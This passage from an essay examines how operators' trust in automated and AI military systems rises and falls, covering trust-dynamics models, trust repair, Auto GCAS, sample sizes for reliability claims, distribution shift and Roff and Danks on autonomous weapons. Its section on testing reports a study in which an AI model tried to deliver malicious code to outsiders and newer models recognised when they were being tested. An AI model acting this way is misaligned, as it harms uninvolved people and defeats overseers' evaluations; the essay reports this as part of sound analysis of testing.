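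Neither study used military staff, who may be more careful or have less time. A headquarters could check its own expectations by asking officers to predict which of 50 typical staff tasks a model will do correctly, then giving the model all 50. If the officers on average predict more successes than the model achieves, they expect too much overall. Comparing their predictions with the results task by task would show whether they can tell in advance which tasks to give the model.

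## How trust changes with experience of the system

An operator's trust in a system depends at first on what she expects of it, and gradually more on what she sees it do. Researchers study this change by asking people to rate their trust after every trial of an experiment and then fitting equations to the ratings. Failures lower trust in all of these equations, but how long the loss lasts varies from one equation to another.

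### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

John Lee and Neville Moray (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant like the one in Muir's experiments. Each participant controlled two pumps and a heater, and could run each one automatically or by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the experiment as 60 trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) reports that one fault lasted a single trial and the other a whole day.

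Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply when one failed. Lee and Moray described this with an equation:

Trust(t) = φ₁ × Trust(t−1) + A₁ × [Performance(t) + φ₂ × Performance(t−1)] + A₂ × [Fault(t) + φ₃ × Fault(t−1)] + a(t)

Here t is the trial number, performance is the plant's output, and a(t) is the unexplained variation in trust. φ₁ is the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly output and faults affect trust, and φ₂ and φ₃ account for the delayed effects of the previous trial's output and faults.

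Suppose φ₁ is 0.6 and a one-trial fault lowers trust by two points. If we ignore the delayed effects, trust will still be 1.2 points below normal on the next trial, 0.72 on the one after and 0.43 on the third, even though the pump has worked throughout. Lee's (1992) thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which grew out of this work, also reports that the effects of a fault are spread over several trials.

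The equation has separate terms for output and faults because an operator can lose trust in a faulty pump even if she corrects the output by hand. Muir and Moray also found that distrust of one function of an automatic component spread to its other functions, but not to independent equipment. A crew that notices an error by a drone's recogniser may therefore start to doubt the drone's navigation too, even if the two share no software.

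### When operators take over

An operator who switches off the automation has to do the job herself, so her decision should depend on her confidence in her own manual control as well as her trust in the automation. Lee and Moray therefore asked people about both. In a 1994 paper, they reported that operators tended to use the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and to take over when it did not.

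In Lee's thesis, a model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. The biases, which a later experiment linked to operators' general attitudes to automation, accounted for some of this. The comparison between trust and self-confidence may still help explain why trust scores alone can predict reliance so poorly, as they did in Porter and Fealing's cartridge-sorting study.

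The rule also means that a small change in trust can cause a large change in behaviour. An operator with trust of 7 and self-confidence of 6 will keep the automation on if a fault lowers her trust to 6.5, but take over if it falls to 5.5. A novice with the same trust but self-confidence of 4 would leave it on in both cases. An operator who takes over sees less of what the automation can do and gets more practice at manual control, so she may never switch back. Either choice could be wrong, because the right one depends on whether the operator actually controls the plant better than the automation does.

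### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which trust works more like a tally. They represent it with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The predicted trust is the mean of the curve:

Trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. If both amounts are 1, α and β are counts of successes and failures, plus imaginary ones that represent what the operator believed at the start.

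| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After three successes and one failure | 11 | 3 | 0.79 |
| The same, if a failure counts three times as much | 11 | 5 | 0.69 |

With equal weights, one more success brings trust back to 0.80. If a failure counts three times as much, it takes nine.

Early failures do more damage than late ones in this model. A single failure of weight 1 lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.73 when the tally is 8 and 2, but only to 0.79 when it is 80 and 20. Over a long period, trust settles at

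r × w_s / [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f]

where r is the system's rate of success, w_s is the weight of a success and w_f is the weight of a failure. If the system works 90 per cent of the time and a failure counts three times as much as a success, trust settles at 0.75 however long the operator uses it.

Failures can do more harm than successes do good, and the threshold for acting on an alert, described earlier, already allows for that harm. An operator who demands a higher estimate of the system before acting, and also lets her estimate settle below 0.90 because failures are harmful, counts the same harm twice.

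Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images. The drones' threat alerts were right on 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the 100 trials. The model predicted each person's trust from the other participants' data and that person's occasional trust reports. Its typical error was 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's type of equation. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because Guo and Yang had to adapt it to their data.

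The model fit poorly for people whose trust swung widely and for four who almost always reported very low trust. It also assumes that the machine's ability never changes and that the operator learns at once whether the machine succeeded. Both assumptions are doubtful for a recogniser that gets software updates and whose crew may wait days to learn what was actually at a location.

The two models also treat order differently. The Beta model gives a trust of 0.69 whether the failure came before or after the three successes, because it uses only the totals. In Lee and Moray's equation, trust is lower if the failure came last. Dekarske and colleagues' experiment gives some support to the idea that order matters. Eighty people searched a hidden grid alongside software agents that reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the objects they found. For the group that worked with agents of different ability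 in quick succession, a model with a memory of earlier trials predicted trust better than one without. The improvement was moderate, and the researchers suggest that people may give extra weight to recent events.

### How much more a failure counts

Yang and colleagues measured how an automated aid's individual successes and failures affected 75 people's trust in it. Participants studied 150 pictures and then, on each of 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. They answered once alone, saw the aid's advice, answered again and learned whether they were right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

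| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When the person's own answers were the same, bad advice lowered trust about three times as much as good advice raised it. An unbiased operator would show much the same pattern, although researchers often treat it as a bias against failures. In the Beta model with successes and failures weighted equally, when trust is 0.75, a failure lowers it three times as much as a success raises it, because the operator expected a success.

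Trust levels after 40 trials are a better test. They averaged 57 for the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 74 for the 80 per cent aid and 82 for the 90 per cent aid. If those ratings had stopped changing and can be read as probabilities, the formula implies that people gave a failure between 1.4 and 2 times the weight of a success. Guo and Yang also fitted larger weights for failures than for successes in most participants. So failures probably do carry extra weight, but less than the threefold difference in the table suggests.

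People also differ in how quickly they gain and lose trust. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated robot swarm that searched for survivors. About a third were quick to lose trust and slow to gain it, 59 per cent gained and lost it at roughly the same rate, and 8 per cent, or about four people, were quick to gain it and slow to lose it. However, "poor performance" meant that the swarm found survivors more slowly than before, not that it gave a plainly wrong answer, so people may not have seen it as a failure. In the equation fitted to the group that lost trust quickly, better performance slightly lowered trust, so that group may not have been reacting to performance at all.

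The experiment more clearly supports the idea that trust carries over from moment to moment. Williams and colleagues could predict a person's next trust rating almost entirely from the current rating and recent performance, and adding the rating before that barely improved the prediction.

Trust also stabilises with experience, provided the system behaves consistently. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a study of automated driving in which trust rose gradually, dropped drastically when participants saw that the automation was imperfect, and recovered gradually if no further errors followed. These participants kept riding in the car, so they could see it perform well again.

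### What a 2026 simulation adds

Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated teams of people and robots. The simulated people gained trust when a robot succeeded and lost it when one failed. Kalluri compared the results with a meta-analysis of real experiments. Four of the eight correlations with trust fell within the meta-analysis's range, and the eight ranked in roughly the same order as in the meta-analysis, with reliability having the strongest effect.

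In the simulation, Kalluri set each failure to count 1.5 times as much as a success, so the results can't show that failures count more. Even with this weighting, total gains in trust exceeded total losses in every scenario, partly because successes can be much more common than failures.

But the scarcity of failures can't be the whole explanation. With robots that were 30 per cent reliable, outcomes alone should have produced losses about 3.5 times as large as gains (7 × 1.5 / 3), but the simulation produced losses about half as large as gains. Most of the gains must have come from something other than outcomes, probably the robots' messages and other features Kalluri built in to raise or repair trust.

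In Kalluri's simulation, the ranking of scenarios by final trust mostly reflects where trust started. The worst robots ended with the most trust, but trust in them started at 70 out of 100 and rose only to 73. In a scenario with 90 per cent reliable robots, trust rose much more, from 20 to 38. A real crew might keep its first impressions for just as long, but this simulation is not evidence that it would.

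### Why some failures cost more trust than others

A failure can reduce trust by more or less depending on what happens next. In Yang and colleagues' study, when participants had the right answer and the aid advised the wrong one, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the aid's answer and by 3.7 if they kept their own. The aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. Participants chose whether to switch, so the two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is worrying for a military crew. A drone that labels a bus as a launcher is equally wrong whether or not somebody catches the error, so the crew should remember the mistakes it catches as well as those that cause harm.

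Mistakes on tasks that look easy especially damage trust. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) gave people an aid for detecting targets. If the aid made mistakes on easy cases, people trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult ones, where they needed it most. Yang and colleagues found only weak evidence of a similar effect: trust fell by 5.0 points when people had the right answer themselves and by 4.2 when they did not. As with language models, the cases that people find easy may not be easy for the machine.

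Researchers who ask about trust only at the end of a run can also miss the effect of early failures. Desai and colleagues (2013) found that when a robot's reliability dropped early in a run, people trusted it less at the time, but questionnaires after the run did not show the loss. A unit that surveys its crews only at the end of an exercise could miss the day when they stopped using the system.

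Operators can only react to failures they know about. Suppose a system works 90 per cent of the time and its crew mistakes half of the failures for successes. The crew then sees a success rate of 95 per cent. If the crew gives failures three times the weight of successes, its trust settles at about 0.86, compared with 0.75 if it had seen every failure. That is close to the system's actual success rate of 0.90, but only because the crew's missed failures happen to offset most of the extra weight it gives to the failures it sees. If the crew later got better feedback, its trust would fall even though the system had not changed.

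### What repairs trust

Several experiments have tested whether a message from the machine can restore trust after a failure. In *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, people played a game resembling a first-person shooter with a robotic partner that failed to detect an approaching enemy. The robot then gave an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the message included regret, and it recovered most when the message also included an explanation.

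Soldiers' trust may be harder to restore after an error than civilians'. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) ran the same simulated house search with a civilian and a military group. Halfway through, the software partner gave wrong advice. An apology helped the civilians' trust recover, but the researchers did not find this effect in the military group. When participants were told beforehand how uncertain the advice was, trust was higher in both groups, but the drop in trust after the error was smaller only among civilians.

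Repeated failures also make trust hard to restore fully. Kalluri cites a 2023 experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the four repair strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored a robot's perceived trustworthiness after three trust violations.

An apology does not make a recogniser more likely to detect the next enemy. If the apology restores a soldier's trust in a system that still misses the same kind of enemy, he is worse off than if he had stayed suspicious. He would learn more from watching the system pass a test it had failed before.

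An explanation of a system's failure may need to cover its priorities as well as its errors. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, distinguish failures caused by mistakes from those caused by decisions. A drone might leave a patrol because it lost track of the patrol or because its program ranked another target higher. Better sensors could fix the tracking problem, but a commander would have to change the ranking.

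Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust repair as one part of keeping trust sufficient throughout a mission. The team may also need to reduce trust, for example when conditions no longer suit the robot. It can also reduce how much trust it needs by temporarily giving a person more control. If a robot watching a building finds a civilian who needs help to evacuate, a human could decide what to do so that the team doesn't have to trust the robot with that decision.

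Webb and Hunt also propose estimating trust during the mission from signs such as how closely people and robots coordinate their movements, and letting the robot adapt in response. This outline has not been tested. A robot that adjusts its behaviour to raise a trust estimate could reassure people more without being any more reliable. Lowering its autonomy is the safer response because it limits the harm even if the estimate is wrong.

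### The ground-collision system in US fighters

The US Air Force began fielding the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters in 2014. It compares the jet's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, perhaps after passing out in a hard turn, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

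Pilots worried about nuisance activations, in which the collision-avoidance system would take the controls when nothing was wrong, for example during a low-level attack or a dogfight. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" the mission above preventing collisions, so the system waits until the last moment, when an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

Waiting makes sense given what pilots say about such systems. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, cite research in which a prominent reason pilots trusted automation was that it avoided nuisance activations. One pilot thought that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off and lose its protection. In a tally model, one failure with any ordinary weight would not make a pilot with long experience of a system turn it off. The reaction is closer to the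 belief, described in the previous section, that a good machine never errs.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reported on interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of the study. The pilots generally trusted the automatic ground collision avoidance system while keeping what the researchers called a healthy scepticism. They tended to blame its faults on hardware, and reports that it had saved lives increased their trust.

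In 2016 a declassified cockpit video showed the system recovering an F-16 whose student pilot had lost consciousness. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the system with saving about a dozen pilots.

So pilots came to accept the system fairly early, while evidence of its value accumulated over most of a decade. The interviews can't separate the effect of the saves from the effect of having few nuisance activations. Both probably mattered, in different ways. Most pilots will never need the system, so it nearly never activates for them, and one needless activation would stand out. They learn about the saves from other people. Guo and Yang's 2020 model leaves out such secondhand evidence, but Kalluri describes a 2024 successor that includes what people learn from teammates.

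Trust in the system could also change how pilots fly. A cue on the pilot's display shows that an automatic recovery is approaching, and Ho and colleagues found that this cue could affect flying behaviour. A pilot might rely on the cue to judge how low she could fly, but the system's past saves would not show whether it was reliable for that purpose.

### Building trust in uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force hopes to repeat this success with its uncrewed jets, the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Frank Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, expects operators to trust them after simulations and exercises. Stassis quotes him as saying, "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time."

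An uncrewed wingman is much harder to learn about than a collision-avoidance system such as Auto GCAS. Auto GCAS has one job, to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and it is easy to see whether it succeeded. A wingman may have to keep formation, search, jam radars and help attack targets, and its success at some of these jobs is harder to judge.

Kendall's experience shows how easily trust in an AI system can extend from one task to another. In May 2024 he rode in an experimental F-16 while AI flew it in a mock dogfight. The Associated Press reported that he had seen enough to trust the AI with deciding whether to launch weapons. Although the flight was good evidence that the AI could manoeuvre, it provided little evidence that it could make that decision well.

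Simulators can give pilots a lot of experience cheaply, but if the real aircraft behaves differently, that experience makes pilots slower to notice. Suppose a pilot starts with a tally of 8 successes and 2 failures, then sees a simulated wingman succeed on 81 of 90 missions. Her trust rises from 0.80 to 0.89. If the real aircraft then fails on five of its first ten missions, her trust falls only to 0.85. A pilot who had skipped the simulator would be at 0.65, much closer to the aircraft's actual success rate of 0.50. Long practice is valuable if the simulator resembles war closely enough for its record to justify predictions about the real aircraft.

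One remedy is to have the simulated wingmen fail in varied and realistic ways, including some that pilots could miss. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) exposed some people to an aid's failures during training. Those people later checked the aid's recommendations more thoroughly than people who had seen no failures in training. The experiment had only 24 participants, none of them pilots, but the approach is easy to try.

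Live exercises are better for finding out whether that training worked, because the aircraft, weather and radio links are real. Webb and Hunt recommend agreeing beforehand on when the level of autonomy will change and who will then be in control. An exercise could test that agreement by recording when each pilot took over and comparing those times with when the wingman was failing. Pilots who took over only after a failure had ruined the mission would need different training from pilots who never let the wingman finish a task.

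## When a performance record supports a prediction

A pilot who has seen a simulated wingman succeed on 81 of 90 missions will probably expect it to succeed on the next one. Written out in full, her reasoning has more steps than the count suggests:

1. The system did well in these trials.
2. The next use resembles the trials.
3. The system has not changed since the trials.
4. So it will probably do well next time.

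A performance record is a log of a system's successes and failures, including when, where and under what conditions they occurred. It directly supports only the first step. The second and third steps also depend on facts about the mission and the software, which a count of successes doesn't include.

### How many successes are enough

If a recogniser is right with probability R on every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it is right n times in a row is R^n. A recogniser that is 95 per cent reliable completes ten trials without an error about 60 per cent of the time, so ten successes in a row are weak evidence that a system is more than 95 per cent reliable.

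To claim 95 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials that a system no better than 95 per cent would get through them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

0.95^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

They therefore need 59 successes without a failure. For 99 per cent reliability, the same calculation gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 successes, and for 99.9 per cent it gives 2,995. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, testers who see no failures in n trials can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

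Testing alone cannot, in practice, support the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same shortcut, an aircraft type would need about three billion flight hours without such an error, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 340 years. Engineers therefore have to argue for such figures from the design as well as from the record.

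The 95 per cent confidence describes how reliably the test rejects substandard systems, not how likely a system that passed is to meet the standard. Suppose an army tests 1,000 recognisers, of which 900 are 94 per cent reliable and 100 are 99 per cent reliable. About 23 of the poorer ones and 55 of the better ones will complete 59 trials without an error. Nearly 30 per cent of the systems that pass will therefore be less than 95 per cent reliable, because the army tested so many poor ones.

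The test also rejects 45 of the 100 better recognisers. Testers can reject fewer good systems by running 93 trials instead of 59 and allowing one failure. A system that is 99 per cent reliable then passes about 76 per cent of the time, while a poor system is still about as unlikely to pass as before.

A contractor could make a system look more reliable than it is by restarting the count after every failure. A recogniser that is 94 per cent reliable has a 2.6 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, but a 23 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts. A buyer who sees only the successful attempt will be misled, so the record has to include the abandoned ones.

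### Trials that are not independent

Sixty images of vehicles may come from only six flights, with ten images from each. If the light was good on one flight, it was good for all ten of its images, so testers learn less from ten correct labels on those images than from ten correct labels on images from ten different days.

A rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The number of trials in each group is m, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). With ten images per flight and a ρ of 0.5, the 60 images count as about 11 independent trials. Eleven successes support a reliability of only 76 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, compared with 95 per cent for 60 independent successes.

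Six more flights would double the evidence, but taking more images on the same six flights would add little. A hundred images per flight, or 600 in all, would be worth about 12 independent trials.

Testers can't estimate ρ from a record with no failures, because every result is the same, so they have to know how the trials were collected. A contractor's claim of "600 correct identifications" is therefore hard to interpret unless testers also know how many flights, days and places the identifications came from.

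### A new place

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) describes a test of an experimental target-recognition program under conditions that differed from those of its earlier uses. The account comes from remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. The program did well when one sensor viewed a lone surface-to-surface missile from the side and above. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above.

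Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, even though it estimated its own accuracy at 90 percent. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

The 90 per cent was the program's confidence, not its measured success rate, although people sometimes retell the story as a fall from 90 to 25. Simpson gave no figure for its accuracy under the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the poor result. Military Times writes that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes only a test with different data.

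Even with these gaps, the case shows why a system's own confidence can't establish that a new use resembles the old ones. The program had learned to label images and to score its confidence from the same kind of images, so when the images changed, both the labels and the scores became inaccurate. A crew that acted on 100 alerts scored at 0.9 would have expected about 10 to be wrong, but about 75 would have been.

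More varied training images would help, but armed forces often cannot get them. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that systems become brittle when their training data come mostly from one vantage point. A car company can film pedestrians from every angle, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers are scarce. Developers increasingly add synthetic images generated from real ones. These may well help a system handle a new camera angle, but they are less likely to prepare it for a type of camouflage that was in none of the originals.

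When a system moves to a new place, sometimes only the frequency of each condition changes. A performance record broken down by condition can then still support a prediction. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects overall but fewer than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts identified 84 per cent correctly.

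Suppose Maven was right 60 per cent of the time overall but 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions, which made up a fifth of the cases. It must then have been right 67.5 per cent of the time in good conditions. In a place where half the days were bad, a planner should expect it to be right about 49 per cent of the time. The 2024 figures are too old to describe today's Maven, but the calculation works for any system whose record includes the conditions at the new place.

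### Satellite images across regions and years

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested changes of place and time together in WILDS, a collection of benchmarks that test models on unfamiliar data. In one benchmark, a model classifies satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use. The researchers trained the model on images taken before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards.

| Accuracy | New images from the training years | Images from later years |
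|---|---|---|
| Average | 59.7% | 53.0% |
| Worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% |

The averages suggest a modest decline, but in Africa, the worst region, the model was right on less than a third of the later images. Breaking down the older results by region would have given almost no warning of this, because the worst region was then only 1.4 points below the average. A force that had checked a model's record in a region could therefore be badly wrong about how well the model works there a few years later.

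Larger models reduced the problem but did not remove it. By 2022, classifiers built on much bigger pretrained models averaged roughly 70 per cent accuracy on the later images, but still got fewer than half right in the worst region. Those models are now long out of date, and current ones would probably score higher. But a higher average would not show that the gap between regions had closed, so a buyer should ask for the regional figures too.

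### The same system later

A system's name can stay the same while its software changes. For example, an update that raises a recogniser's accuracy from 90 to 92 correct labels on a set of 100 images might correct five of the ten old errors and introduce three new ones. A crew that had learned the recogniser's old weak points wouldn't know about the three new ones. Running the new version on the same images would reveal them, but only if someone compared the results image by image and not just the totals.

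The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, warns that repeated training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. It also tells testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to fit other hardware. The version that runs on a drone's small computer may not make the same mistakes as the version whose performance was recorded in a laboratory.

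Sensors change as well. A new camera can alter colours or sharpness, and an old one can collect dust and scratches. Either way, the recogniser's input changes even though its code stays the same, so the record applies to the combination of software and sensor.

Outdated data can make a prediction wrong even if the system has not changed. If 2 per cent of the buildings in a target database change use each year and nobody updates the entries, about 18 per cent of the entries will be wrong after ten years. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* attributes the strike on the school in Minab to data from before the school opened, about a decade earlier.

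Enemies who adapt are a harder problem, because they can choose which cases the system faces next. A recogniser might find 95 per cent of tanks and miss only those under one kind of net. If the enemy learns this and covers nearly all its tanks with these nets, the recogniser will find almost none, even though its past trials were a fair sample of the tanks it faced at the time.

A performance record can go out of date quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Excalibur is not an AI system, but any system that depends on a signal an enemy can disturb is vulnerable in the same way. In those six weeks, a unit that logged one use a day would have had 42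 results, fewer than the 59 it needs to support even 95 per cent reliability.

A crew can watch for such changes without waiting for 59 new trials. It might agree to stop and investigate after two failures in any ten uses. If the system is still 95 per cent reliable, a set of ten uses will trigger a needless investigation about 9 per cent of the time. If reliability has fallen to 70 per cent, the crew will detect the drop in about 85 per cent of such sets. This works only if the crew learns promptly whether each use succeeded, which drone analysts often can't do.

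Software can give an earlier warning by comparing new images with the training images, since this doesn't require knowing the correct answers for the new images. Engineers call a change in the inputs data drift. A drift warning means the performance record may no longer apply, but it doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. An enemy's new decoy might also look ordinary enough not to trigger a warning.

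### Dividing the record

An operator about to use a recogniser in a northern winter, with an infrared camera and the latest software, would ideally look up how it performed under exactly those conditions. Suppose a force has recorded 1,000 independent trials without a failure, spread evenly over four regions, four seasons, three sensors and two software versions.

| Record divided by | Cells | Trials in each cell | Reliability supported in each cell, at 95% confidence |
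|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1,000 | 99.7% |
| Region | 4 | 250 | 98.8% |
| Region and season | 16 | About 62 | 95% |
| Region, season and sensor | 48 | About 21 | 87% |
| Region, season, sensor and version | 96 | About 10 | 74% |

The same 1,000 successes support a reliability of 99.7 per cent or 74 per cent, depending on how many cells the force divides them into. To support 95 per cent in each of the 96 cells, the force would need 5,664 trials without a failure, and 28,704 to support 99 per cent. Real records are also uneven. A force may have hundreds of summer trials at its home range and none in winter in the country where it is about to fight.

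Leaving the record undivided doesn't solve the problem, because the figure of 99.7 per cent applies to the next use only if that use is a random draw from the same mixture of conditions. It isn't a random draw if the operator already knows that it is winter.

Testers can run fewer trials by dividing the record only where they have reason to expect a difference in performance. Because an infrared camera responds to heat, they might group cool days in spring and autumn together. If engineers can show that a software update changed only the menus, testers can still use results from the old version. These are engineering judgements, and a wrong one hides differences that dividing the record was meant to expose.

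Combinatorial testing, which the manual recommends, also reduces the work. Testing all 96 combinations once takes 96 trials, but 16 carefully chosen combinations can include every pair of conditions, such as winter with infrared. Those 16 trials can reveal a fault that always appears when two conditions meet. They would miss some faults that appear only when three conditions meet, and they are far too few to estimate reliability.

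Operators can also change the mission when the record has no test results for a condition they expect to face. For example, if nobody has tested the recogniser on snow, the crew might let it point out possible vehicles but check every label by hand.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Even a test in the right place and season can differ from real use. The contractor's engineers may be standing by to repair faults, the crew may be rested, and the exercise may end before the batteries run down. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes in its work on testing military AI that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. A recogniser could label images more accurately without helping its crew find targets sooner, for example because the crew uses the time saved to double-check.

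A newer difficulty is that advanced AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In October 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, that Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to uninvolved outsiders in 60 per cent of simulated cybersecurity exercises, compared with 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's newer models also suspected far more often that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers could not tell how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

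More trials of the same kind would not settle that question. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 299 successes support a prediction about the 300th test but tell us very little about a mission. Testers could make the exercises harder to distinguish from ordinary work, or log the model's behaviour in real, low-stakes use. A conventional target recogniser doesn't raise this worry, because it labels an image the same way wherever the image comes from.

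### Roff and Danks's argument

Some scholars doubt that any record could justify trust in a truly autonomous weapon. In *"Trust but Verify"*, Roff and Danks (2018) begin with ordinary equipment. A soldier trusts a rifle because it has fired when she pulled the trigger, and she doesn't need a view about its goals. This kind of trust depends on predictability and reliability, and it is appropriate for any artefact that has enough of both.

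Roff and Danks argue that the past actions of a truly autonomous weapon are a poor guide to its next one. The weapon adjusts its actions to its surroundings, which keep changing in war, so it may do something it has never done before. Soldiers would need a deeper trust, closer to the kind they have in one another, which comes from understanding the values, beliefs and dispositions behind a choice. Roff and Danks conclude that the way armed forces buy weapons, train soldiers and deploy both doesn't let soldiers develop that understanding.

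A hypothetical armed drone has orders to keep enemy vehicles off a bridge. In every exercise, it has waited near the bridge and attacked vehicles that approached. In the war, without any malfunction, it attacks a fuel depot six kilometres away, where a friendly patrol is hiding, because it calculates that this will stop more vehicles. The patrol knew the drone's perfect record, but could not have foreseen the attack without also knowing that the drone ranked stopping vehicles above staying near the bridge.

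Roff and Danks's argument covers fewer weapons than the title of their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, might suggest. They focus on machines that select and attack targets without human intervention, respond to changes in context and make plans that go beyond a local goal. They thought such machines would probably arrive in the near future. A Patriot battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive, but it doesn't make plans of this kind. Roff and Danks also distinguish planning from learning. A drone whose software never changes after testing can still surprise soldiers, because a fixed planner can produce a new plan in a new situation.

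It is less clear how soldiers could learn a weapon's reasons. Asking it may not work. In the Security Institute's simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often continued an attack even though it said, when questioned separately, that the attack would harm real people. Designers could give soldiers something more modest, such as a ranked list of the drone's priorities and tests in which those priorities conflict. The patrol near the fuel depot would have benefited from such a list, but its confidence in the list would have rested on the tests, so it would still have relied largely on a record of performance.

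### Can limits on the mission restore predictability?

A commander can make an autonomous weapon more predictable by restricting where, when and against what it operates. If the drone at the bridge may attack only vehicles on the bridge, and only for the next hour, it can no longer attack the depot. The restriction also reduces the number of trials needed. One region, one season, one sensor and one software version make a single cell, and 299 successful trials in that cell are a realistic goal.

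*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* supports this reply. It accepts that unreliability should affect how, when and where forces use such weapons, but denies that unreliability justifies any blanket conclusion about them. The Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09* (2023) takes a similar approach by requiring a weapon to complete engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions or, if it cannot, to stop or seek further input from an operator.

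McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* (2022) that, in international discussions, states mostly ask whether humans can constrain a system's behaviour tightly enough, and almost never discuss relying on trust. On this view, a soldier who is sure that a drone cannot fire beyond a certain bridge has less need to know why it acts as it does.

Limits work only if they cover what causes the failures. A boundary on a map does not stop a school bus from driving onto the bridge. The Patriot batteries in 2003 defended a limited area against a limited class of targets, and friendly jets flew into that area. The limit also has to hold when the rest of the weapon goes wrong, so a fuel tank too small to reach the depot is more dependable than a line of code in the same software that makes the plans.

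So the reply succeeds for many weapons that armed forces would want to use, such as a ship's defences against missiles on the open sea. Roff and Danks could answer that a weapon confined so tightly is not the kind they were discussing. That is fair, but their argument then applies mainly to weapons with broad freedom to plan, and a commander can often choose not to grant that freedom.

### Is a good average enough?

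Another reply is that nobody needs to predict each action if the overall results are good. Artillery crews can't say exactly where each shell will land, but they know how widely the shells normally scatter and plan around it. If an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target on 1 per cent of missions and a crewed system did so on 2 per cent, a commander would have a strong reason to prefer the autonomous one, even if its individual decisions were hard to explain.

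It is sensible to judge an AI system against the existing alternative. A National Academies study of how the US Air Force tests AI says that end users will in any case compare an AI-enabled capability with how the system performed before it had AI. By that standard, the 2024 figures would have been a reason not to leave identification to Maven alone, because it was right 60 per cent of the time and human analysts were right 84 per cent of the time.

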